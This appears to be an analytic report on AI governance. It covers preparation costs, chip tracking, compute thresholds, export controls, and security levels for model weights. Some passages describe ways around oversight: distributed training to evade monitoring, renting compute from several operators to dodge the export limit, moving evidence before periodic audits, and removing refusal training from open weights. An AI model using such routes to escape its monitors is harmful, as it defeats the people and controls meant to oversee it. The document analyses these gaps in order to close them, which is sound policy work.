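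A second set of invented figures shows how much a government might pay to prepare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes a loss of $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. The government has a 30% chance of averting the disaster without preparation and a 60% chance with it. Preparing is therefore worth 30% of $50 billion, or $15 billion.

A preparation that costs $2 billion easily passes this test. A restriction that costs $50 billion in lost innovation fails even if it is certain to avert the disaster, because raising the chance of averting it from 30% to 100% is worth only $35 billion. If the possible loss is ten times larger, the same 30-point improvement is worth $150 billion and the restriction passes too. People who disagree about restricting AI may therefore disagree only about how bad the worst outcome could be, and they should still agree on the $2 billion preparation.

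In this example, starting in 2028 instead of 2027 lowers the odds that the preparation is ready in time by 15 percentage points. If the preparation is worth $15 billion when it is ready in time and nothing when it is late, the delay has an expected cost of $2.25 billion, which is more than the preparation itself costs.

### Closing dates that nobody can see

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, meaning the ability to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied how countries could halt AI development. He has strict restrictions in mind, under which countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips in monitored data centres and inspect one another.

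Barnett grades each of the 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse it. A model is "catastrophically dangerous" here if it could cause enormous harm, greatly help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

| Can governments reverse it? | Chips | Limits on training | Dangerous models | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | – | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including heavier use of inference | Training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate without people | – |
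| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Training spread over many small sites; research restrictions that fail | – | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to evade chip monitoring | – | – | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

All three of the problems listed for dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse, largely because nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a trained model is gone. The political problems are easier to reverse because governments and voters can change their minds.

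These grades describe each problem by itself, but Barnett also maps which problems could cause others. Eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to somebody training a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, evasion of chip monitoring and states refusing inspection, are reversible. A country could refuse inspectors for five years and then let them in, but by then it could have trained a model that nobody can reliably get rid of. So a problem that governments can fix may still do permanent harm, which affects the answer to the fourth question.

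Barnett also argues that nobody can see the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it. Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model currently takes 100 times as much computation as a group could use unnoticed, that gap would close in about four years at the slower rate and in just over one year at the faster rate.

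Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because a clear warning may come too late. This is a good argument against waiting for a warning, but it doesn't show how early to act or how much to spend. Somebody could have made the same argument in 2016 and, if AI progress stalls, could make it again in 2036. It is most persuasive for measures cheap enough to be worth having even if the closing date is distant.

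### Leaving AI to the market

Some people would rather not prepare at all. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, disagree, but they offer two examples in its favour. They think the US government's largely hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better than its 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also believe that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

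The best objection to leaving AI to the market is that governments won't stay out forever. Almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes about as important to armies as those weapons are, governments will step in, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate hastily and badly. The market approach makes most sense if AI remains an ordinary technology, but many supporters of that approach expect AI to transform the world, so even they have reason to want regulators who understand it.

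### Restricting AI until it is proven safe

Others want to stop companies from developing more powerful AI until they can show that it is safe, much as drug companies must for a new medicine. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

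*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) observes that every rule for pacing AI fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A requirement to prove safety limits the risk but could delay AI for any length of time. With a fixed delay, the length of the wait is known, but AI could still be dangerous when it ends.

The strongest argument against a long wait is that people will also die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In Bostrom's models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

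This result depends on counting only people who already exist. According to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but postponed it. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all of them from ever existing.

Bostrom's argument is also no reason to delay preparing. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan under many of the assumptions tested is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A government could enforce such a pause only if it already had the means to recognise when to pause and the legal power to act.

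### Preparing now and restricting later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments build the ability to regulate now but hold off on restrictions until they clearly need them. They assume that within ten years AI could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody knows what that AI will be like. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

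Under this strategy, governments would require companies to report on their most capable models, protect employees who reveal dangers, test models themselves and help companies guard their weights. They would hire more AI experts than they currently need. Legislators would write flexible rules, some triggered only by stated conditions, and let agencies update technical definitions, which can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

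Spending almost unlimited public money on this, as Winter and Bullock would, makes sense only if the possible loss is itself almost unlimited. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in human history justifies a measure's cost. But in the example above, a measure with a 5% chance of delivering its $15 billion benefit is worth $750 million, and a government that spends more than that could be neglecting better measures.

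The hardest part of the strategy is deciding when to stop waiting. If Barnett is right that points of no return are invisible, even well-informed officials could miss one. Officials following Winter and Bullock's plan might also recognise a danger and be unable to stop it quickly, because the plan deliberately leaves out a radical expansion of emergency powers. Their concern that a government could abuse such powers is serious. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be using emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

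An economic model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) suggests a way to reduce this problem. In the model, a company learns about the harms and benefits of its technology as it works, but the regulator can't see what it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should leave research untaxed up to a hard limit and then stop it, whatever the company believes. Without that limit, the company may keep finding weak reasons for optimism and never stop. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the limit as it learns, so expertise is still valuable. A government could combine Winter and Bullock's preparations with a limit that it sets in advance and revises in this way.

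A light first law could also forestall stronger regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this criticism of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Winter and Bullock see a similar danger in federal laws that block state rules before there is a national replacement. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse such a block. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by leaving states free to go further, as all three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would do.

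Libertarians have the opposite fear, that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits that nobody can rule this out but argues that companies may also benefit. If the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies would probably prefer competent, targeted rules to improvised ones.

### What preparation costs industry

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement from their institute, LawAI, is more careful, acknowledging that some safety measures slow innovation and saying only that a certain class of policies would not impose significant costs.

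The claim is most convincing for reporting. A rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. According to Winter and Bullock, the companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The burden would have been small mainly because the companies were already running the safety tests they would have reported. Protecting whistleblowers also places little burden on companies, although they might have to fight some frivolous lawsuits. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome.

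Companies' lobbying suggests they expect other rules to cost more. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against it, as Winshell reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). But liability can cost a company far more than reporting, so the lobbying is weak evidence against the cheapest measures.

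Security measures slow work more visibly. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to work on it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so little hardware stood idle, but work on the company's most capable model slowed sharply.

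Barnett's measures for tracking chips would be even more expensive. Chips would work only if their location could be verified, and governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases, so these buyers would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, but chip makers would have to redesign products and might lose customers, and small companies would depend more on the large ones that own the data centres.

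Winter and Bullock are therefore roughly right about measures that inform the government, but measures that postpone a closing date tend to cost more because they limit what companies can sell or how they can work. Preparing can be worthwhile even when the cost isn't negligible. In the example above, a preparation with only an even chance of being ready in time is worth up to $7.5 billion, nearly four times its assumed price.

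## Tracking chips and data centres

Verification means checking that a company or state is doing what it promised. In AI it usually starts with chips, which, unlike trained models, can't be copied unnoticed. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Barnett notes that these factories rely on a few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest.

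AI data centres are hard to hide. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Outside researchers can identify the largest sites and estimate their computing power in H100 equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training in 2023. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025.

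Tracking chips helps most before a dangerous model exists. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips are enough to run it. Inspectors who know where every large data centre is can watch for training runs, but to stop people using a model that has already spread, they would have to find clusters of only a few chips.

### From sales records to monitoring

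A full tracking system has five parts. The lead times below are rough and run from the decision to act.

| Step | Lead time | Does it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Record who receives each chip | Months | Partly, through old invoices |
| Locate existing chips | One to two years in countries that cooperate | Yes, apart from smuggled and secret stocks |
| Make new chips report their location | Months for software, several years for tamper-resistant hardware | Software can, hardware can't |
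| Tell training from inference | Six to eight years or more for the most critical mechanisms | Only with equipment added at the site |
| Keep manufacturing concentrated | Months to align export rules, then constant upkeep | No |

Recording sales is the easiest step, because chip makers know where they send their products and governments only have to make them report it. No complete public record exists yet. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a figure based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI says OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. A register should also record chips when they are made rather than when they are sold, or it would miss the chips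 that Google and Amazon install in their own data centres.

Nvidia already keeps part of such a register for its own purposes. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that the company wants to know who each neocloud's customers are before allocating chips to that neocloud. Neoclouds are firms that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power.

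To trace chips sold years ago, officials can combine invoices with satellite images and electricity data. This is easier because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Officials would need to visit more than the frontier developers, because much of that computing power lies outside the top companies, according to Epoch AI. Smuggled chips lack accurate paperwork, and armies may not want theirs counted. Information on China is especially limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists limitations in its Chinese data and says that owners there may have become more secretive.

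### How a chip reports its location

The usual method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a two-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer, as long as the key stays inside the chip.

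Nvidia's free tool Fleet Intelligence works partly this way. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool combines these delays with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each chip were as powerful as four H100s, together they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026), which also cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that location verification methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from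 China, but not always from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait. Nvidia will also send people to check in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Operators can install reporting software on machines they already own, so it can cover old chips. But a dishonest operator has a strong incentive to interfere with it, and monitoring must resist tampering if a rival state is to trust it. Barnett proposes chips that work only if their location can be verified, which would make cheating harder. Chip makers would have to design this feature in from the start, however, so the software should come before the hardware.

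### What a delay adds

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose this continues, the total stock grows at the same pace, and every chip sold from a certain date reports its location. After t years, the share of the world's AI computing power in unmarked chips is

unmarked share = 2^(−t/0.75)

This gives about 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. The assumption about the total stock is reasonable, since Epoch AI found that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured, close to the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales.

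Although the unmarked share is shrinking, the old chips will stay unmarked until they break down or their owners scrap them. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year from 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, it will reach about 38 million in January 2027, and all of it would be unmarked if reporting started then. If reporting started nine months later, the unmarked stock would be about 75 million. Even 1% of 38 million is 380,000 H100 equivalents, more than the largest AI data centre in the world had in June 2025.

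Growth in computing power may slow. Epoch AI notes that it has already fallen from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and sees some sign of a further slowdown, though not a statistically significant one. If doubling took 18 months instead of nine, the unmarked share of computing power would fall more slowly and would still be 25% after three years. But a nine-month delay would then add about 40% to the unmarked stock instead of 100%.

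These figures support introducing a crude system now rather than waiting for a good one. If tamper-resistant reporting took six years to arrive and nobody used software reporting in the meantime, the stock of unmarked chips would grow eightfold, even if its doubling slowed to once every two years.

### Telling training from inference

If governments want to limit the training of new models but let people go on using existing ones, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Inference, or running a finished model, mostly consists of separate requests that small groups of chips can handle alone. Inspectors could look for this difference in network traffic and power use, without reading anyone's data. They could also have a developer log its work, then check the logs themselves by repeating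 a sample of the calculations on a machine they trust.

None of this is ready for use between countries that distrust each other. Barnett describes early work that has yet to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations or become able to withstand attacks by states. A growing part of training is also becoming harder to tell apart from inference, because in reinforcement learning a model makes enormous numbers of attempts at practice tasks.

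The most critical mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to be ready, long after March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If governments had to limit training before then, they would need blunter methods. Barnett mentions two: full access to everything that runs on the chips, or inspectors who confirm that the chips are switched off. The first exposes trade secrets, and the second stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Research into better monitoring is therefore worth funding even if it comes late, because later restrictions could then expose far fewer secrets and stop far fewer harmless uses.

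### Why compute thresholds weaken

Suppose a law covers every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the amount needed for the same ability after t years is

10^26 / g^t

Barnett's estimates of g range from 3 to 60. After two years, what used to take 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 if g is 3, or 3 × 10^22 if g is 60. The number of operations needed would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 after about 25 months if g is 3, or seven months if g is 60.

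Converting the operations into a number of chips makes it easier to see what this means for inspectors. The conversion assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and that the training run lasts 100 days.

| | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| In two years, at 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
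| In two years, at 60 times a year | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8 |

Inspectors can find 29,000 chips and probably 3,200, but not eight. Estimates of how fast the number of chips needed for a training run is falling vary so widely that it would be unwise to plan on either extreme. Even at the slow rate, a run that now needs a conspicuous data centre would fit in an ordinary one within a few years.

These estimates describe how quickly others can match an ability that one developer has already achieved. The first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably still come from a developer with a very large data centre, so a compute threshold can cover that model even if it misses the imitations. Legislators can also lower the threshold every year, although it will then cover more and more harmless projects.

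Distributed training makes monitoring harder because developers can spread one run over many sites, each of which may be too small to attract an inspector. Frontier developers and smaller groups both publish research on how to do this efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. Looking for suspicious transfers is unlikely to stop a competent adversary.

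Inference scaling means improving a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, as AISI did in its hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview. A threshold based on training compute does not count this extra compute. But long inference can require many chips, so some of the most dangerous uses may need large data centres that inspectors would already be watching.

### The US rule on remote access

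The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Training a frontier model on rented chips was not a concern at the time, and the decision stood for 17 years.

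A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

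On the assumptions above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit seems strict today. After two more years of efficiency gains, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 14 months at the slow rate, or in about a day at the fast one. BIS will have to keep lowering the limit for the rule to stay equally strict.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Data centres that already exceed the limit for Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

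Much depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese company can hide behind a front company, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sellers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked data centres that work as one. A customer might therefore get around the limit by renting a little from each of several unrelated operators and combining the results through distributed training. The rule also restricts who uses the chips rather than what they do with them, so it doesn't cover a US company that trains a dangerous model at home.

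### Chip bills in Congress

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed them for the first time on December 3. None of the three is law yet. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

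- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Allied countries would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line. The main companies affected are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

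The MATCH Act would do the most to keep chip manufacturing concentrated. Tracking new chips is fairly easy while a few factories make them, but would become much harder if many countries could.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to the tracking system described above, but the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers only chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. Most AI chips are in US data centres, so even full compliance would leave the majority unmarked. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, and on current trends the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold in that time.

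Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose on-site audits instead of location signals, and that the text requires only "periodic" audits. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The remedy is to arrive at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspectors already do.

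### Smuggling

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Johnson, US policymakers are also examining whether Alice Huang, of the Chinese company Megaspeed, is a Chinese government asset. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion of AI chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. The main reason to want location reporting is that it would produce a reliable count of smuggled chips, which nobody has published.

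*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that buyers take the risk of smuggling because of a $2.8 million markup. It also reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia can refuse to serve anyone who won't accept such conditions because demand for its chips still exceeds supply. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

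A company that enforces such rules voluntarily can drop them. The shortage that gives Nvidia this power may end, or a competitor may offer similar chips with fewer checks. A legal requirement on all chip makers would be more durable, and easier to introduce while Nvidia is already asking for much the same thing.

### Objections to tracking chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account on software, but it doesn't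 show that anyone can build hardware that withstands a determined government.

Location reports pose little privacy risk, because they reveal a chip's location but not its use, and an accuracy of 20 miles identifies little more than the city. Customer lists are more sensitive, because a neocloud that shares them reveals its customers to its supplier. It would be better for a public agency with a duty of secrecy to hold them. Monitoring what chips compute is the most intrusive step, and the objection to it will get stronger. At present only large data centres would have to accept it, but if a few dozen chips became enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies too. Barnett expects that governing AI through chips would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train such a model.

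Tracking also costs money. Nvidia gives its software away, but somebody has to pay for inspections and redesigned chips. Bans on sales to China, not tracking, account for most of the money that chip makers stand to lose. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Tracking without a ban could even increase legal sales, since officials can approve exports more readily if they can check later where the chips are.

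The most serious objection is that buyers may turn to other suppliers. China is building up its own chip industry, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese officials called the three bills a threat to global supply chains when US lawmakers moved in July to add them to the defence bill. Limits on chip-making machines can slow China down but not stop it for ever, and chips made there would be outside any American tracking system.

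Export bans and tracking can therefore work against each other. A ban keeps chips away from a rival now, but it also helps end the concentration of manufacturing that makes tracking possible. A government that mainly wanted to be able to monitor AI later might do better to sell China some advanced chips on condition that the chips report their location. China might well refuse chips that report to an American company, and would be more likely to accept them if both countries had agreed on who receives the reports.

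## Securing trained models before they are copied or released

Training a frontier model takes a data centre that inspectors can find, but the trained model is a file that a few chips can run. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A published model of that size takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

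### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that keeps the weights to itself can still switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the ban on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026). An order like this would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

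A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing its weights, but people who have the weights can often remove that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When AISI tested recent open models for hacking ability, the models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

A model is hard to delete completely, even if it never leaves the company. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. A developer who deleted all of them could still fail to convince a rival government, because inspectors would have to establish that no copy exists anywhere. Tamper-proof training logs wouldn't be enough proof, since a developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved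 problem.

If a model would be too dangerous to exist at all, governments have to stop it before training. After training, Barnett argues, they would at least have to monitor everything the developer runs, and a copy might already be outside the developer's control. For less dangerous models, proving that they were deleted matters less than good security and control over who uses them.

### Four decisions in order

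A developer makes up to four decisions about a model, and each one exposes it to more people.

| Decision | Who can now misuse or copy the model | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Train it | Thieves and insiders, from the first saved version | A secure data centre, a forecast of the model's abilities, officials who know about the run |
| Use it inside the company | Staff, and the model itself if it misbehaves | Limits on access to the weights, complete logs, monitoring of what the model does |
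| Give outsiders limited access | Customers and contractors, who can use the model without holding a copy | Vetted users, filters, a tested way to cut off access |
| Publish the weights | Everyone, permanently | Tests of modified versions, time for defenders to prepare, any government review |

Laws and company policies can easily overlook internal use of a model because nothing is on sale. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had developed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect that companies close to automating AI research will get more value from using their models internally than from selling access (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). A safeguard that starts at release would come too late for a model already in internal use.

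A company can still correct mistakes if it gives people limited access to a model without releasing the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 with blocks on hacking requests, and separately offered the same model, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. Earlier in the year, a few contractors had used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work through a flaw that stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could still cut off their access because they didn't have the model's weights.

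In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks of safety work. It gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

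GLM-5.3 also shows why developers should test modified versions of a model as well as the original before publishing it, since others can add capabilities to it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same.

### Security levels for weights

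In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, they identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to states, could carry out each. SL1 protects against amateurs and SL3 against criminal gangs or insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

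Thiergart estimated in *Security* (May 2025) that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was an informed guess, because companies did not publish their levels. They have also had 18 months to improve since then.

Anthropic has disclosed more than its security level. That same month, it introduced ASL-3, a stricter standard for protecting weights, and applied it first to Claude Opus 4. It also narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed for novel biological weapons, or can automate AI research.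 But Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because those with weaker protections would then determine how fast AI advances.

In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

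Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, published in March 2026, covers the measures that take longest to build. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in sealed-off sections of a network with no outside connections, and the hardware would limit how fast data could leave. At one megabit a second, for example, a terabyte would take three months to leave, giving defenders time to notice.

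Companies can't add much of this quickly, because they need specially constructed buildings and chip makers need years to design the necessary protections into their products. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. To have SL5 in force by then, it would have to decide by September 2027, and the buildings and chips would have to be ready before the later target year of 2029.

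SL5 could also make a company's work much harder. Keeping each set of weights in one building might rule out training across several sites, and it is unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Thiergart has asked whether a company could serve customers at that level. So it makes sense to prepare the buildings and hardware now and delay the strictest working rules until a model needs them.

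Protecting a model's weights doesn't protect the techniques used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal a valuable one. Thiergart argues that companies should secure their models even if open models are close behind, because security also protects against sabotage. A rival that has caught up has even more reason to damage the other side's models, and losing a few weeks could be decisive if AI is rapidly improving itself.

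### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the gap, and AISI has made its own for hacking.

| Published | Measured by | Abilities | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

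AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

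Both organisations compare models that are available to at least some outsiders. Developers can use stronger models internally before releasing them, so their real lead is probably longer. For everyone else, the gap is the time they have to fix software before similar hacking abilities become available without safeguards. The hardware needed to run models of a given ability also shrinks quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

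### The dispute over open weights

Open weights have advantages. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did worse. The June ban also strengthened the case for openness, because foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight, while those running an open model would have been unaffected.

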